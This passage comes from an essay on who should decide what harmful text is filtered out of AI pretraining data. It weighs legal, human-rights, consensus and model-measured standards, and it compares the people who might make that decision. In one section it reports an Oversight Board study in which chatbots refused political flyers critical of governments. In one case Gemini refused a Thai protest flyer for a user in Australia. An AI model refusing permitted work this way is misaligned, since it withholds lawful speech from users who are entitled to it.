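The claim about learning has some support. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes that major training collections contain hate speech and disinformation, and that models pick up harmful associations from them. On harm, a chatbot's answer to one person has a tiny audience by the standards of incitement law, though a popular chatbot may give similar answers to millions. The claim about prevention is the weakest. Experiments have found lasting benefits from deleting technical knowledge about weapons, but much more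 doubtful benefits from deleting hateful language.

The argument also leaves out the difference between writers and readers. Most laws against racist tracts punish spreading them but not reading them, and Germany's incitement law exempts material used for research, teaching or reporting. Sexual images of children are an exception. Possessing them is a crime, and every copy prolongs the abuse of a real child, so a developer must delete them regardless of what a model would have learned from them.

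Court records, histories and hate-speech detection show where the argument goes wrong. Anyone may publish a judgment, so a filter that deletes one makes a mistake even by the argument's own standard. Histories are lawful too, but their sources may not be. A scholar can quote the Rwandan broadcasts that called for the killing of Tutsi, but rebroadcasting them as a rallying cry would be a crime. If a filter removed the broadcasts and kept the histories, the training data would contain only the passages that historians quoted.

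The argument for heavy filtering fails for hate-speech detection, because the filter would delete the texts that a moderation tool has to recognise. The heavily filtered models that Longpre and colleagues trained performed worst at this task.

### What courts allow in their own records

The law on what public archives may contain fits a text collection better. Courts and government agencies have long had to apply it to documents that strangers will read years later for unknown purposes. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Pile of Law* that developers learn from this practice. They gathered about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources and studied the rules behind it.

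The jurisdictions examined share a minimum standard of privacy. Virtually all of them protect the identities of minors, and none normally publishes account numbers, identity numbers or dates of birth. Beyond that, national values differ. American, Canadian and Chinese courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases, while German courts omit them.

The rules on offensive language depend on how someone uses a word. Professional codes in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid judges and lawyers to use racist epithets, but judges commonly spell out such words when they quote evidence. A filter that copied this practice would delete epithets used as insults and keep them in quotations. Henderson and colleagues conclude that word lists are too crude for this task. They treat the courts' practice as a minimum and accept that developers may have reason to go further.

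They also used sentences from U.S. Supreme Court opinions to test whether toxicity classifiers could do better. The table gives the scores of four tools for three of these sentences. The ToxiGen column gives the scores of a classifier released with the ToxiGen dataset.

| Decision | What the sentence does | Profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Denies citizenship to the free descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
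| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Quotes a ban on interracial marriage that the court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Explains that the majority needs no protection against discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.51, all four tools would remove the sentence from *Loving*, but three of them would keep the one from *Dred Scott*, perhaps the most notoriously racist decision in American history. The share of sentences scored as toxic in civil rights cases rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when courts were ending legal segregation and often had to quote the laws they struck down. The length of a passage also affects its score. When the researchers added two sentences on either side of sentences that ToxiGen had scored as toxic, the scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, even for some plainly abusive sentences.

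One of the paper's reasons for stricter filtering is weaker now that models can process far longer passages. Many models of the time processed at most 512 tokens at once, so a long quotation could fill the whole passage, and the model would learn the insult without the judge's comment.

Courts are still an imperfect guide. They publish names and insults partly so that the public can check on judges, a purpose most web pages don't have. The work also focuses on American rules. And courtroom conduct rules forbid crude words more firmly than prejudice, so a polite essay on why a caste is unclean would pass a filter based on them.

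### The law of the developer's country

A developer could filter according to the law of its home country. The best argument for this is that law has democratic legitimacy. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about how AI systems should act, but much of its reasoning also applies to what they are trained on. Legislators debate in public, judges give reasons, and years of disputes test what a law's words mean. A company's safety rules are usually shorter and vaguer, and few people outside the company have any say in them.

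If developers removed only what their own country's law forbids, their filters would differ greatly. An American developer would keep nearly all the racist text on the web, while a Chinese developer would delete calls for Taiwan's independence. Kolt and colleagues claim legitimacy only for law made in democracies under the rule of law, so a Chinese company has a practical reason to follow its government's list, but their argument doesn't give it a moral one. Users abroad, such as a teacher in Kenya whose school uses models from both countries, have no say in either country's laws.

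Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could work out which country's law applies to each action, for instance from the user's location. A guardrail could do that, but a pretraining filter can't, because it is applied before the model has any users.

Defenders can reply that the developer's own law is therefore the natural starting point, since it is among the few laws that certainly apply at that stage. They can add that it need only be a minimum, and Kolt and colleagues themselves call legal compliance a "lower bound". That is sound, but it leaves most of the standard undecided. Developers already have to obey the law at home, and in the United States that law leaves almost every decision about hateful text to them.

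### International human rights law

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, argued that national laws are unsuitable for companies that want common rules for users all over the world. He proposed "human rights by default", meaning that social media companies should hold their own rules to the conditions that bind governments: legality, legitimate aim and necessity. This would also help a company resist a government that demanded more censorship. Susan Benesch adds in *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020) that no other source of speech rules is as widely known or formally adopted as human rights law.

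Companies are not parties to human rights treaties. Their human rights responsibility comes from the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. Some AI companies have drawn on human rights texts voluntarily. Anthropic trains Claude's behaviour using a set of written principles called a constitution. Part of the original version was based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Kolt and colleagues report that this is no longer true of the revised version.

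International bodies have begun to apply the idea to training data, though none of the texts discussed here specifies which documents a developer should delete. In October 2025, free-expression experts from the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and regional bodies for the Americas and Africa issued the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. It calls on companies to train AI systems in line with human rights law and to examine the effects on free expression at every stage. In June 2026, the UN human rights office also included training data in the checks it recommends, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), drafted for its member governments, warns that badly designed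 filters on finished chatbots could amount to censorship. For training data, it mainly recommends better quality and a wider range of languages and cultures.

Critics of Kaye's proposal had predicted this vagueness. The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, argues that human rights law is too "indeterminate and contested" to settle most hard cases. Companies may adopt its language because it requires little of them and makes their rules look legitimate. Brenda Dvoskin gives an example in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation* (2019). The European and inter-American human rights systems disagree about blocking speech before publication, yet both positions are compatible with article 19 of the ICCPR. A platform therefore cannot use the article to decide whether to screen posts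 before they appear.

Even trained readers disagree about individual texts. For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two of the researchers checked 150 chatbot answers against the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration. They disagreed, for example, about whether an answer expressing reluctance to live next to drug addicts violated anybody's rights or merely stated a preference. Organisations disagree much more broadly. The *Joint Declaration* assumes that companies can train models lawfully if they take enough care, while Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) finds that chatbots and similar products built on unlawful web scraping conflict with human rights law by design. On that reading, a better harm filter would not remove the conflict.

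Some scholars defend the law. Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, offers what she calls an alternative diagnosis of its supposed limits, and stresses that a body of law once confined to states and individuals now also covers relations with businesses. Applied to a pretraining filter, Kaye's three conditions do give several fairly definite answers:

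- **Legality.** Kaye notes that a government's restriction fails this condition if it is secret. Most leading developers do not publish their filters' definitions of harm, so they would fail too.
- **Legitimate aim.** Protecting other people's rights is a permitted aim, but protecting a government's image is not. A filter could not remove accurate reports merely because they embarrass a state.
- **Necessity.** The developer must show that deletion works and that nothing milder would. Deleting racist forum posts would be hard to justify for a model that stays on a company's servers, since Li, Chen and colleagues reduced toxicity further in a model that had seen such posts. The case is better for an open-weight model, whose users can strip out later safeguards, and better still for weapons knowledge.

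Human rights law also generally protects four of the five example texts compared earlier. Whether it protects the fifth, the claim about caste, is disputed. Many of the deletions that governments want are easy to judge, though the critics are right about hard cases.

A more serious difficulty is identifying whose right a filter restricts. A page removed from the training data stays online, and its author may be glad that a model won't train on it. The loss falls on users, who have a right to receive information. But a developer could answer that it has no more duty to train on a page than a bookshop has to stock a book. The Guiding Principles can't compel the developer to comply, so this standard depends heavily on whether the developer is willing to accept it.

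### Only what nearly all legal systems forbid

Developers could avoid imposing one country's values on another by removing only what nearly all countries forbid. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons give this approach some support for filtering weapons knowledge. Hate speech law gives it far less, as the table shows. The table uses five of the speech lists described earlier: article 20 of the ICCPR, the criminal laws of Canada, India, and England and Wales, and South Africa's constitution. It treats sex and gender as one category, and nationality and national origin as another. For England and Wales, it includes colour, nationality and ethnic origin, which the Public Order Act 1986 names in its definition of racial hatred.

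| Lists that name the category | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Race, religion | 2 |
| Three | Nationality, ethnic origin | 2 |
| Two | Colour, sex or gender, sexual orientation | 3 |
| Canada only | Age, disability, gender identity or expression | 3 |
| India only | Place of birth, residence, language, caste or community | 4 |

The five lists name 14 categories between them, but only race and religion appear on all five. Requiring a category to appear on four lists instead of five adds nothing, and requiring three adds only nationality and ethnic origin. Adding countries can only shorten the shared list. The United States has no list to add, and Japan's speech law protects people of foreign origin but names neither race nor religion, so including Japan in a strict count would leave no shared categories.

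Even legal systems that share a category may set different thresholds for it. The next table counts the verdicts of the seven legal systems on the five example texts, on the assumption that the mockery is deliberate and that "nearly all" means six of the seven.

| Text | Unlawful or probably so | Disputed | Allowed | Removed if nearly all forbid it | Removed if any forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
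| Claim that a caste is unclean | 2 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Mockery of a prophet | 2 | 2 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Judgment quoting a genocidal slogan | 0 | 0 | 7 | No | No |
| Leaflet defending same-sex love | 1 | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Call for a region's independence | 2 | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |

A filter that followed the consensus would keep all five. It would remove the claim about caste only if every disputed verdict went against the text.

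People whom few governments protect have good reason to object to a rule based on agreement among governments. That agreement partly reflects which groups have had the power to get onto legal lists, so the rule would leave out groups that lacked that power. Under the two shared categories, race and religion, Dalits, gay people and disabled people would be protected only when someone also attacked them for their race or religion.

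Deletion before training is only one form of protection. A company can still train the finished model not to insult Dalits, and can adjust that training for different countries. The consensus also covers more outside hate speech, including direct incitement to genocide, sexual images of children and, under the privacy rules that Henderson and colleagues found, children's names in court cases and people's account numbers. A developer can delete these with little risk of imposing a foreign morality. But if the consensus were the complete standard for hateful text, a filter would remove almost none of it.

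### Everything that any legal system forbids

A cautious company might instead remove whatever is illegal in any country. One model could then serve every market with less legal risk, and the filter would protect every group that any country protects. A company with many foreign customers and a small legal department could find this attractive.

The rule deletes four of the five example texts and keeps only the judgment. The strictest government decides each question for everybody. Russia alone is enough to remove the leaflet from the training data of a model used in Canada, even though Canada would protect the leaflet's author. The list of groups also has no clear end, because India's law adds "any other ground whatsoever" to the categories it names.

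Some commercial models already behave somewhat as if they followed such a rule. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers in Australia asked them for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticise the authorities and 34% of requests about places where the law restricts such criticism. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer for a protest against Thailand's king and mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy, although that law did not bind a user in Australia.

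The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Training data, later training and deliberate restrictions are all possible, and models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. The pattern did not hold for opinions, which the models refused to give about the two groups of governments at similar rates. The study shows that a country's speech restrictions can affect users far outside its borders, an effect that a filter based on every country's prohibitions would have by design. The study is not evidence that anyone filtered pretraining text by foreign law.

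Supporters could answer by combining only the lists of protected groups and leaving out laws that protect rulers, religions or the unity of the state. This is an improvement. The filter would keep the leaflet and the call for independence, because neither attacks a group.

But a developer would still have to choose how hostile a text must be before the filter removes it. With the American threshold of imminent violence, a filter that covered all 14 categories would keep all five texts, while a threshold based on attacks on human dignity would probably remove the claim about caste. A filter can therefore cover many groups and still remove little, as long as the developer does not also adopt the lowest threshold in the world. This approach would address the complaint that Dalits and disabled people are left out, without letting every government veto political writing.

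### Harm measured in the model

The remaining option is to judge text by its effect on a model, regardless of whether the text is legal. A developer would train two small models, identical except that only one was trained on a certain kind of text, then give both the same safeguards and compare their behaviour. If the text made the finished model more harmful, and deleting it removed little useful knowledge, the developer would delete it. The best argument for this standard is that it tests whether deletion prevents harm, which speech law leaves unproved. It can also show that a lawful text is dangerous. Publishing technical papers on a virus may be legal, for example, but a model trained on a collection of them could help a user make a weapon.

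Ngo and colleagues described an early method that partly followed this approach in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wrote phrases that expressed harmful views, used a language model to calculate how likely each phrase was to follow a given document, and deleted the documents that made the phrases likely. They argued that what to remove should depend on the social setting in which people will use the model, and that developers should have human evaluators check the results before using the method.

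The main danger, which the same researchers identified, is that anyone can write the phrases. A government could choose ones that criticise its leaders and use the method to delete the opposition's writing. Measuring harm always requires a definition of it, so whoever chooses the test must still decide what counts as harm, which the standard was supposed to avoid. The toxicity results of Longpre and colleagues, for instance, cover only what Perspective rates as toxic. In practice, small models also may not predict how large ones behave, and a general-purpose model has no single social setting.

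Measurement is still useful. Applying a legal standard also requires a definition of harm, plus an untested guess that deletion will help. A test of a model's behaviour is easier to dispute, because critics can read the questions, run them again and add their own. Human rights law can exclude the worst uses of a filter, such as silencing an opposition, which is not a legitimate aim however well the filter achieves it. The two standards work best together, with experiments to show whether a deletion reduces harm and the human rights conditions to limit which harms a developer may try to reduce.

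The claim about caste is a good case for such a test, because the law is so divided on it. A developer could train one model with essays that defend untouchability and another without them, then ask both to rate job applicants or marriage partners from different castes. The essays might make little difference, since a model can learn the same preferences from ordinary matrimonial advertisements. In that case the developer would have no good reason to delete them, and would do better to work on how the finished model treats Dalits.

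## Who should decide, and by what procedure

Even testing how a text affects a model requires someone to define harm first. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about the definition, often for defensible reasons, so people who reject a filter's standard need some other reason to accept the filter.

### What makes a decision legitimate

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why developers might need to give the people affected by a model a say in its values. Reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer can't prove to those who object that its own are correct. Supporters of democratic methods want to justify the choice of values by giving everyone affected a say instead. Steingrüber and Baum think these supporters still have a lot to show, including that a model's rules coerce its users and that experts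 could not prevent the coercion just as well.

Calling a pretraining filter coercive may overstate its effect, since a user who dislikes one model can switch to another. But switching helps less when developers reuse each other's filtered datasets, as the Apertus team did.

A decider can be judged by five tests:

- **Consent:** the people affected have agreed to the arrangement or can easily leave it.
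- **Competence:** the decider understands the technology, the languages and the law.
- **Accountability:** somebody can penalise or replace the decider.
- **A say:** the people affected can influence the decision beforehand.
- **Contest:** they can challenge the result and sometimes win.

The last two have some support in human rights law. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), a report by the European civil society group ECNL, applies the right to take part in public decisions (article 25 of the ICCPR) to language models that moderate content.

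The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines a power as legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. On this view, a filter can be accurate and still illegitimate. A weakness of the definition is that a majority may be content with a filter that deletes a minority's writing. Abiri's practical advice avoids some of this problem. He wants rules made in institutions that people already recognise, explained in terms they know, and open to a "credible second look" by someone impartial.

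Giving people a say can conflict with choosing competent judges. Defenders of voting sometimes cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a large group of fairly competent voters is very likely to be right. If 101 people judge a text independently, their majority will be right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, and that the theorem presupposes a correct answer. Raters who have never heard of Chamars will tend to make the same mistakes about caste, so recruiting more of them won't help.

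### Developers deciding alone

Most developers choose their own filters. They know the technology, can act quickly and are affected when mistakes make the model worse. They are affected much less when a filter deletes harmless pages about a small group.

OpenAI publishes a lot about another stage of training. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the company has revised the document since 2024, partly in response to public feedback. OpenAI also says it does not train models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet somebody at OpenAI has to make moral judgements to decide what its pretraining filters remove, and the company has published no comparable document about those judgements.

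*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI in government agencies, warns of "values laundering", which happens when a technical system makes a choice between values look neutral. A phrase such as "safety classifiers" can have this effect, because readers learn from it that a company removed something dangerous but not who judged it dangerous.

Smaller developers may have little say in how harm is defined. The Italian company Engineering describes its pretraining filters in *EngGPT2* (2026) to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but the suppliers of its datasets had already applied the standard safety filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, says that only organisations with a lot of money and expertise can filter a dataset and train a model from scratch.

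### Regulators and standards bodies

A regulator in a democracy can better claim the public's consent, because voters choose the legislators who give it powers, and courts can overrule it. People who use the model abroad have neither protection. Regulators also differ in whom they listen to. The drafters of China's standard for training data included companies that had to follow it but no organisation representing the groups it protects.

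In July 2026 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement. Calvert (2026) explains in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the commission was worried that AI companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert calls this premise speculative.

The public could respond to the call for comments, and companies can challenge the commission in court. But officials have to decide which answers are distorted before they can punish distortion. A cautious developer might then choose its training text to suit the current administration. The commission's independence is also in doubt because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

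Standards bodies can work across borders, and their lists can spread without legal force. Meta, for example, adopted the MLCommons hazard list for Llama Guard 3 voluntarily. The MLCommons working group had plenty of expertise, but companies helped write a test that would grade their own chatbots, and voters cannot replace the group. When MLCommons dropped elections from its list of hazards, voters who thought this was a mistake had no obvious way to challenge it.

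The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is formally more representative, since its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. Its main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, requires a company to assess the effects of its systems and manage its data, but lets the company define harmful text. This is probably the most ISO could achieve. Countries that disagree about whether a model may learn from text that mocks a prophet might still agree that developers should record what they removed.

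### Meta's Oversight Board

An independent panel can review a company's decisions without the company giving up control of its product. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside Facebook accepted that executives alone should not make such important decisions about speech. The company announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It now has 20 members from different countries and professions. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations. By December 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

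In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use advanced language models to moderate content. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asked for regular audits and independent oversight of such systems. On 1 October the Board opened a public consultation. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asked how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how well they handle less common languages, when a person should take over, how users should be able to appeal, and how to test and audit the models. The Board plans to use the answers, along with confidential access to Meta's system, to write guidance for the whole industry.

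One comment came from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism. It described an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned with the number six million and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* gives another example, in which users commenting on a report about murdered Israeli embassy workers praised Hitler as "the half moustache guy". No general blocklist would contain these expressions, and many raters would miss them. A consultation can collect such knowledge cheaply, but it favours groups that can afford to pay someone to write a seven-page submission.

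The consultation questions are about systems that judge posts, and none covers what text those systems should learn from. The Oversight Board went further in its July 2026 study of political speech, where it urged AI companies to check for human rights problems at every stage, starting with the selection of training data.

A panel for pretraining filters would need more power than the Board has. Abiri argues that such bodies can improve the way a company uses its power but cannot explain why the company should have it. Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 without waiting for the Board, which criticised the changes three months later. The panel would need a guaranteed right to inspect removed text as well as the written rules, because *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) finds a critical gap between platforms' rules and the way AI enforces them. It would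 also have to act before training, while the developer can still easily restore a page.

Companies other than Meta do not seem eager to submit to a panel. When the Board published its July study, Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that none of them had publicly shown any interest in working with it.

### Asking a representative public

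Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the democratic approach in 2023 by asking 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. Participants voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online tool that governments have also used. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

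To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. The software sorted participants into opinion groups by how they voted. For each statement *s*, it then multiplied together the estimated probabilities that a member of each group *g* would agree:

*GAC(s) = product of P(agree | g, s) over all groups g*

Suppose there are two groups. If 90% of one and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group and 10% of the other agree, it scores 0.095, even if the second group is tiny. A small group can therefore block a rule it strongly opposes, provided the software identifies it as a group. In this experiment, the software identified only two groups. A minority making up 1% of the population would have had about ten members in the sample, too few to influence the score much unless they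 happened to vote with a larger bloc.

The organisers also made important decisions. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this screening had produced poor data. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion. They removed duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant proposals and anything "hateful or offensive", which left 275 statements. So the organisers had to decide what was hateful before the public could give its view.

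Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's existing ones. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public's model gave less stereotyped answers on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this experiment to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

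OpenAI recruited a more international group for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

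The remaining disagreements matter most for a harm filter because they clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where filter builders also have to decide what to allow. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the answers, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) mentions political content as one area the company updated.

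OpenAI was less willing to change rules at the top of its hierarchy, which users cannot override. A pretraining filter is even harder to override, so by the same logic the public would have the least influence over it. The company acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, and that such a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

Both experiments concerned the answers of finished models. The two models that Huang and colleagues compared had the same pretraining data. Researchers could adapt the method by showing people web pages and asking whether a model should learn from each one. Participants would need to understand how this differs from deciding what may stay on a website.

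### Affected communities

A representative sample gives small groups little influence, so some projects have directly involved the people concerned. BigScience, a research project of more than 1,000 volunteers in 2021 and 2022, built a text collection called ROOTS in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62% of the text, and the rest came from a web crawl, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2022).

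Fluent speakers helped set the crawl filter for their own language. The organisers asked them to tailor its word list to pornographic spam rather than sexual vocabulary in general, and to let some spam through rather than delete good pages. The Shutterstock list had caused trouble in C4 because nobody had adapted it this way. The volunteers were competent and had a real say, but they were mostly researchers who had chosen to take part, so they did not necessarily represent other speakers of languages such as Swahili or Vietnamese.

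Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their lands and their languages, goes further. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applied this principle in 2018 when it collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days to build speech recognition tools. It kept control of the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. This meets the test of consent better than any other case here. It works because Te Hiku holds the recordings, whereas a web crawler can copy a Māori web page without asking anyone.

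Communities also disagree internally, and an outsider then has to decide who speaks for them. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill against caste discrimination, which the governor vetoed. Dalit activists had campaigned for the bill, while some Hindu organisations argued that it would stigmatise Hindus. A developer who asked "the Indian community" whether to add caste to a filter would hear both views. Dalits have the better claim to be heard on abuse of Dalits, but Hindus who fear suspicion also have a fair claim to be heard on how a classifier treats ordinary discussion of their religion.

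### Filtering little and setting limits later

None of the six deciders does well on every test, so developers could leave more of the decisions until after pretraining. Under this pluralist alternative, they would filter little of the pretraining data and let countries, deployers (organisations that build products on a model) or individual users set their own limits. Canadian users could then have Canadian rules, and a moderation company could use a model trained on the kinds of abuse it was meant to detect.

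OpenAI is already adapting one global model to different countries, although for broader reasons than speech law. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* (February 2026) describes a pilot in Estonia that gives students a version of ChatGPT suited to the local curriculum and teaching methods.

Classifiers that take a written policy as input make separate limits practical. An older classifier learns only from labelled examples, so changing its rules means relabelling and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a text from the operator and reason about how the policy applies to the text before giving a verdict. The operator can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again immediately.

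An Indian deployer could therefore supply the model with India's law on untouchability, and the model should then flag the claim that a caste is unclean. The same model should let that claim pass if an American deployer instead supplies a policy against urging imminent violence.

Current accuracy is limited. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get about the same score. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, however. It also tested the models only on its own policies, so the results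 do not show how well they would apply a criminal code.

OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, the company used up to 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety check. To save computation, it often uses a small classifier to pick out the texts that need a closer look.

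The pluralist alternative still leaves open who decides, because some deployers are governments. A ministry that licensed a model could supply a policy against criticising the king as easily as one against racial hatred. OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The Oversight Board usefully proposes telling users when a legal restriction or government request has affected an answer, and which country it came from. Even without this safeguard, limits applied after pretraining have an advantage over a filter that follows the world's strictest laws, because a Thai restriction could apply in Thailand without affecting users in Australia.

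### When anyone can download the model

The main objection is that users of open-weight models can remove any limit added after pretraining. Filtering before pretraining has held up better, at least for knowledge about biological weapons, and it takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues first searched for technical terms and ran a more careful classifier only on the documents that matched, so the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that training took.

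This objection is decisive for weapons but much weaker for hate speech, which requires little knowledge. Pluralists can therefore accept removing sexual images of children and detailed weapons knowledge from pretraining data for everyone, and leave hateful language to limits applied after pretraining. A developer releasing open weights would have more reason to remove other material too, but would still need evidence that each extra deletion reduced harm.

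### What each safeguard costs and catches

Whoever decides, some procedures make mistakes easier to find. The table compares six of them, using mistakes and gaps described in earlier sections.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it would have caught or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the taxonomy and threshold | Little money, but some risk that people will evade the filter | Missing groups, such as castes and the poor, in filters whose definitions are secret |
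| Reporting removal rates by group | An audit of a sample, with uncertain guesses about authors | C4's frequent removal of pages that mention gay people, which outsiders documented about two years after its release |
| Labelling text instead of deleting it | More text to store and train on | The loss of court opinions that quote slurs |
| Keeping removed text for audit | Storage, security and legal risk | Harmless pages removed from C4, which researchers could study only by rebuilding the collection |
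| Dating every revision | Very little | The unannounced changes to Perspective behind part of the 49% fall in toxic test prompts |
| Taking complaints | Staff, and delay until the next training run | Absurd matches, such as "married to" on the Hatebase list |

The first step is to publish the definition, because outsiders need it to judge everything else. Companies can reasonably worry that publishing it will help abusers get around the filter. That is a serious problem on a social network, where people post to be read the same day. It is less serious for pretraining filters because few people write web pages to get them into training data, although propagandists have a motive to do so. A developer could publish its categories, protected groups and thresholds but keep its list of weapons terms secret.

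Removal rates are useful only with the right denominator. A developer should report the share of all pages about a group that the filter removed and, separately, the share of harmless pages about that group that it removed. Stranisci and colleagues could not calculate the first figure in their audit, but their results show why a report should also cover what a filter misses. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, the guardrail MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or as unfair to a group. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but checking a sample of them would be an easy way to look for missed abuse.

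Labels leave the final decision to whoever trains the model. The American company Together AI used them in RedPajama-V2, a web collection of about 30 trillion tokens released in October 2023. It attached more than 40 measurements to each document in the main part of the collection instead of deleting every doubtful page. These include a count of words from the Shutterstock list and the site's category in the UT1 list, and a developer who distrusts either list can ignore it. Labels don't help with material that is illegal to possess, and they don't keep weapons knowledge out of a model trained on the labelled text.

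Developers could also label text under several legal standards at once, using a classifier that reads a written policy. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much computation per active parameter as training on it. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model uses about 3.6 billion parameters for each token, so having it read all the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model would add about 17% to the training computation, plus the computation for the reasoning it writes. If a first stage that used little computation passed on only 5% of the text, the addition would fall to about 1% for each policy.

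Keeping removed text costs little. A trillion tokens of English take up about four terabytes, so at ordinary cloud prices a developer could store ten trillion for roughly $1,000 a month. Legal risk is a bigger obstacle, because the text will include personal data and copyrighted work, and a developer must not keep illegal images of children. Keeping only a random sample of a few million documents, open to vetted auditors, would avoid much of the risk and still be enough to estimate error rates for all but the smallest groups.

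Dated revisions let people connect a change in a model to a change in the rules. Abiri recommends stable rulebooks with a public log of changes, advance notice of important ones and a short statement of reasons. Each model's documentation should name the version of the filtering rules that applied to its training data. Otherwise a reader might assume that a definition published in December also applied to text the developer filtered in March.

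Complaints are the hardest safeguard to adapt to pretraining. Abiri wants short deadlines, written reasons, and reviewers with guaranteed access to the company's records. But people can't complain about a removal they don't know about. BigCode, a project that trains models on computer code, built a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?" that lets programmers check whether its collection includes their work and ask for its removal. A harm filter would instead need a tool for checking whether it removed a website, and under which category. One complaint about a phrase such as "married to" could then lead the developer to correct the rule and restore thousands of pages for the next model, though the current model would keep the gap.
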